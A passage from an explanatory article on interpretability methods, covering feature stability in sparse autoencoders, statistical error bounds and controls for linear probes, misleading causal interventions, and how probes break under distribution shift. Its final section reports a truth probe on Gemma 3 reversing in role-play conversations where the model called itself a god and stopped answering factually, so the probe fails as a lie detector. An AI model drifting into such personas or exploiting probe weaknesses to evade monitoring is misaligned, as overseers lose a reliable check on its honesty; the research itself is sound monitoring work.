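| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more often about fragments of words. Longer training did not eliminate them, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

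Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from a shared subspace that each run divides up differently. They built a synthetic example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs tended to find the same plane. In such cases, a claim about the subspace can be true even though every claim about individual directions within it is false, as with eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

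The evidence for this in GPT-2 is weaker. The subspace of the unstable features has an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and a fixed subspace that large would contain about 60% of a random vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not account for every unstable feature.

### Features in untrained networks

Finding interpretable features does not show that training produced them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each feature, and the feature's score measured how well that description predicted where it was active. In many settings the scores for trained and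 random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to about chance in a control that replaced every token's vector with fresh noise at each occurrence.

A random network gives each word a consistent vector. If that vector is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum of the columns of WD with the same coefficients z. Linear structure in the input can therefore persist through untrained layers, and a recovery theorem could also apply to an untrained network.

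Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained networks lack learned features. In their trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models mostly continued to respond to one or a few. They also cite Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

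Reproducibility seems to be a better test of features than verbal descriptions are. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, even though the descriptions could still score highly. This comparison covers only one architecture, but it suggests the stable features in the trained GPT-2 result partly from its training.

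## Testing the claim on a trained network

No existing theorem guarantees that training a language model will make its features linear. But a trained network is a fixed function, so anyone who can run it can measure how well a linear probe predicts a feature from its activations. Standard statistical methods can then use that measurement to bound the probe's true error, however the network was trained.

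### Certifying that a probe works

The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the claim. As in Lee and colleagues' definition, this means choosing a model, a layer, a feature, a distribution of inputs and a tolerance. For example, the claim could be that layer 16 of a certain model shows whether a film review is negative, for reviews drawn at random from one website, with an error of at most 5%.
2. Train the probe on labelled examples, and use only those examples to choose its settings.
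3. Measure its error on fresh examples from the same distribution.
4. Compute a confidence bound on the true error.
5. Run controls to find out why the probe succeeds.
6. Intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses the feature.

Suppose the probe misclassifies 300 of 10,000 fresh reviews, or 3%. Its true error is the rate it would have over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, implies that the true error exceeds the measured one by t or more with probability at most

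exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(log 20 / 2n), or 1.2 percentage points. The true error is therefore at most 4.2% with 95% confidence, and the claim passes.

If we test 1,000 features together, the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. To keep that sum at 0.05, we allow each bound to fail with probability 0.05/1,000, which raises the margin to 2.2 points. The same correction applies if we try all 32 layers of a model on the fresh examples and report the best one. When errors are rare, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality.

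| Tested on the same 10,000 examples | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| One feature at 32 layers | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 features | 5.2% | 3.7% |

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to certify language models. The main condition it states is that the predictor must be fixed before anyone draws the test sample. The examples must also be independent. If the 10,000 examples are 100 tokens from each of 100 documents, only the documents are independent, and the margin grows from 1.2 points to 12.2.

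A probe can also have a low error without detecting sentiment. If only 3% of reviews are negative, a probe that always outputs "positive" has an error of 3%. Testing equal numbers of positive and negative reviews avoids this, as does bounding the error on each class separately.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies similar reasoning to choosing the concept that best describes a neuron. If the measured scores of all the candidate concepts are close enough to their true values, the best candidate will have the highest measured score. With 1,000 candidates scored by accuracy on 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a wrong choice below 1% if the best candidate leads by 5 percentage points, but gives no useful bound if it leads by 3.

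Showing that a feature is not linearly decodable is harder, because a high error may only mean that training failed to find a better probe. We need the lowest error that any linear probe achieves on the sample. If that error exceeds the tolerance by more than the margin, no linear probe meets the tolerance on the whole distribution. Finding the lowest misclassification rate is computationally hard, but least squares finds the lowest squared error exactly. The sample must contain many more examples than the layer has dimensions, since otherwise a linear probe can fit any labels.

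The certificate establishes only that the chosen features are linearly decodable on the chosen distribution. It does not cover unlabelled features, other kinds of input, the angles between directions, or whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Its 95% confidence refers to the random draw of test examples, while δ in the theorem includes the randomness of training. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of training runs fail would require 299 networks, each trained on newly drawn data, all to pass.

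### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to check whether probes were detecting grammar or memorising words. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A probe can learn random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Testing on new sentences does not reveal this memorisation, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences.

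| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on meaningless ones the probe's selectivity. The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the 1,000-unit probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar, because that probe does almost as well on meaningless tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

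*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because the control gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations, which penalises probes that need a long description.

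The best control depends on which shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to distinguish hidden states that succeeded at a task from ones that failed. Success was more common at some positions than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which states were labelled successful. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

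Comparing the trained network with an untrained one controls for structure that comes from the input or the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a BERT language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The title refers to a similar result from a brain-scan study, in which a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs of people because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested.

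The paper proposes a test that repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is 1 plus the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, divided by B + 1. With 19 random networks, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Testing 1,000 features with the correction used above would take 19,999 random networks. Randomising a single block tests where a feature appeared, and using a partly trained network tests when. A feature that fails the test may still be linearly decodable, but this is not evidence that training produced it.

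Shuffling the attribute labels among the inputs reveals overfitting. Errors on fresh examples already account for it, but many studies report other statistics. Lee and colleagues describe work by Guo and colleagues, who found that embeddings aligned with attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they did after shuffling. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) counts a concept as decodable if the average activation changes with the concept's value more than chance would explain. Its method separately tests whether the activations form a named shape, such as a circle, and may leave the shape unnamed. Like other significance tests, these methods do not replace an error bound.

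Nonlinear probes help explain why a linear probe fails. If a nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present in another form, as with the colours of the pieces in OthelloGPT. But a better nonlinear score can also come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A nonlinear probe was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one, but it scored 93.0% on the random version of the task.

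### Angles need their own control

A claim that two concepts have perpendicular directions needs a comparison with random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. For this reason, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Satvik Golechha and co-authors, calls some published findings of orthogonality trivially true. In 4,000 dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 between the directions for sex and language is about what chance would produce, so it is almost uninformative. Alignment is much stronger evidence than orthogonality, since a cosine of 0.2 would be more than 12 times the typical size for random directions.

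The longer version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the covariance rescaling in Park and colleagues' causal inner product makes almost everything almost orthogonal. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) point in nearly opposite directions. Their spread is much larger along the first coordinate, and rescaling both coordinates to have equal spread makes the vectors exactly perpendicular. In a language model, the covariance comes from the whole vocabulary, so the effect is only approximate.

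*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objects that opposite concepts can also look orthogonal after this rescaling. If "happy" and "sad" are perpendicular, subtracting one does not add the other, so steering both ways along a single line no longer makes sense. A fair test would apply the same rescaling to random groups of words and check whether the real concepts behave differently. The objection does not affect a probe's error bound, which does not involve angles.

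### Features that the network does not use

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that six scientific topics formed linearly separable groups in 11 language models. This is evidence that the activations contain information about topic. It doesn't show that the models use the directions that separate the topics, because activations can carry structure from the data that plays no part in the computation.

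Suppose every input to a network is a pair of numbers (x, y) on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Its activations still lie on a transformed version of the curve, because they are functions of the inputs. Someone who studies only the activations could find the curve and mistake it for something the network has learned to use.

Computation can also produce directions that the network doesn't use. Suppose ten ReLU units together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives x². The ten activations span up to ten dimensions, but only one direction affects the output. A method that looks for patterns in the activations won't necessarily single out that direction, and the others may look meaningful because they also vary with x.

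Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one entry for each kind of object needs one active entry per input, while a dictionary of colours and shapes needs two. An autoencoder that favours few active entries will learn the dictionary of objects, even though the network computes with colours and shapes.

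If removing or adding a feature changes the output as expected, the network probably uses that feature. Such interventions can expose a direction that has no effect, but they may not distinguish the direction the network uses from a nearby one with a similar effect.

Others reply that a breakdown that differs from the model's own can still be useful. Knowing that a model represents red squares tells us something about it, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. However, this defence also applies to individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but are often hard to interpret.

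A third response is to use information from later layers, for example by training a dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. Doing so means accepting that one layer's activations are not enough. The added information may not be enough either, because if the next layer only rotates the curve, the curve is present in both layers and still unused.

This limits how useful the theorem outlined at the start would be, but doesn't refute it, because the theorem is about linear decodability. A monitor that only has to detect a topic can use any decodable feature, but an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour needs directions that affect its output.

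### How interventions can mislead

A standard way to test whether a network uses part of an activation vector is to swap that part for the corresponding part of another. For example, a model that adds 27 and 64 may represent the carried 1 along some direction. If so, replacing that part of the activation with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Distributed alignment search learns a reversible change of coordinates, known as an alignment map, that makes such swaps succeed as often as possible.

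The test depends on restricting the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, swaps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the map can act as a lookup table that sends each combination of an original input and a swapped value to an activation that produces the required answer.

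Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a powerful nonlinear map, swaps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The match did not carry over when the training and test sentences used different names, so testing on new names can reveal that a map has memorised its examples. Linear maps did not match the algorithm perfectly in untrained models, and their success roughly followed the model's own success at the task as it trained.

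This makes linearity an assumption of the method. If only linear maps give meaningful results, the method cannot provide independent evidence that features are linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the assumption is plausible because later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. It also states that no nonlinear representation of a variable that affects the output was known in any pretrained large language model, although some known representations have more than one dimension.

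Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron g that is 1 for "woman" and −1 for "man", and no later layer uses it. Suppose another coordinate n is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and its sign determines whether the verb is plural. Then "the man" is at g = −1, n = −1, and "the woman" is at g = 1, n = −1.

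We can also describe each activation by g and a new coordinate u = g + n/2, which is a reversible linear change of coordinates. Then u is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". If we give "the man" the woman's value of u and leave g at −1, then n = 2(u − g) = 3, and the verb becomes plural. The two phrases have different values of u because they differ in g, which represents sex, but changing u with g fixed changes n, which controls number. The swap therefore makes it look as if the model uses the subject's sex to choose between "is" and "are", when it does not.

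Sutter and colleagues proved that linear maps of this kind exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They then found such a map in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the two-dimensional subspace the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.1% on average. Editing the subspace can therefore change the answer, even though the model barely relies on it for addition.

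Removal can also make a used feature look unused, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for what is missing. Sutter and colleagues therefore also moved activations to many points in the subspace and recorded the answers. For a genuine grammatical number feature, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carried 1, however, the direction that separated the original inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

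Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a special case in which later layers completely ignore the separating direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone does not make a feature spurious. The evidence that the network uses a feature is stronger when swapping activations works on new kinds of input, removing the feature harms performance, and ordinary inputs already vary along the direction that changes the output.

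Different interventions can also test different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* gives the example of Arditi and colleagues, who estimated a vector for a model's tendency to refuse requests. They added the vector to activations in one experiment and removed the activations' component along it in another. The result of adding the vector depends on its length, while the result of removing the component depends only on the line the vector spans, so success in both experiments does not automatically support one claim about a single direction.

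*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* offers a statistical test for a whole dictionary. The test replaces a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, limited to a chosen pool of features, and uses this substitute to bound the original model's loss. The bound must account for the change in loss caused by reconstruction and for new inputs that need features outside the pool. It is usually looser than a bound computed directly from the model, which provides no evidence about the dictionary. If the looser bound is still useful, it shows that the dictionary keeps much of what the model needs for its predictions. It does not show that any single entry is a feature the model uses.

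### When the inputs change

A direction can be reliable on one kind of input and misleading on another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to separate true from false answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The classifier worked well on new questions asked without any earlier conversation. But when the questions followed a short exchange establishing that it was "opposite day", the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

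The classifier might have learned which answer the model was expected to give instead of which one was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and looked for a direction that worked in both settings. They then replayed a conversation in which the model came to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about chakras reversed. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, compared with a drop from 99% to 95% on general questions.

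Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation follows the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores reversed when the speaker changed. Clearly fictional science-fiction stories had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter model. The direction may have stopped representing truth during the conversation, or it may always have represented what the current speaker would assert. In either case, a probe fails as a lie detector.

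Steering can be equally unstable, since adding the same vector sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But the steering experiments intervened before the model answered, while the classifier read the activations at the answer itself, so the experiments do not show whether the model uses the direction the classifier found. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations and concepts.

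An overall error rate can hide such failures. If 1% of inputs come from conversations like these and the probe is wrong on all of them, they add only one percentage point to its error. Each important kind of input therefore needs its own test sample and error bound. With 100 independent examples of one kind, the margin is 12 percentage points.

Without a sample from the new distribution, a general guarantee has to add to the old bound the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. If that distance is 0.1, the bound of 4.2% becomes 14.2%. The distance between single questions and long conversations is 1 because no input belongs to both, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.
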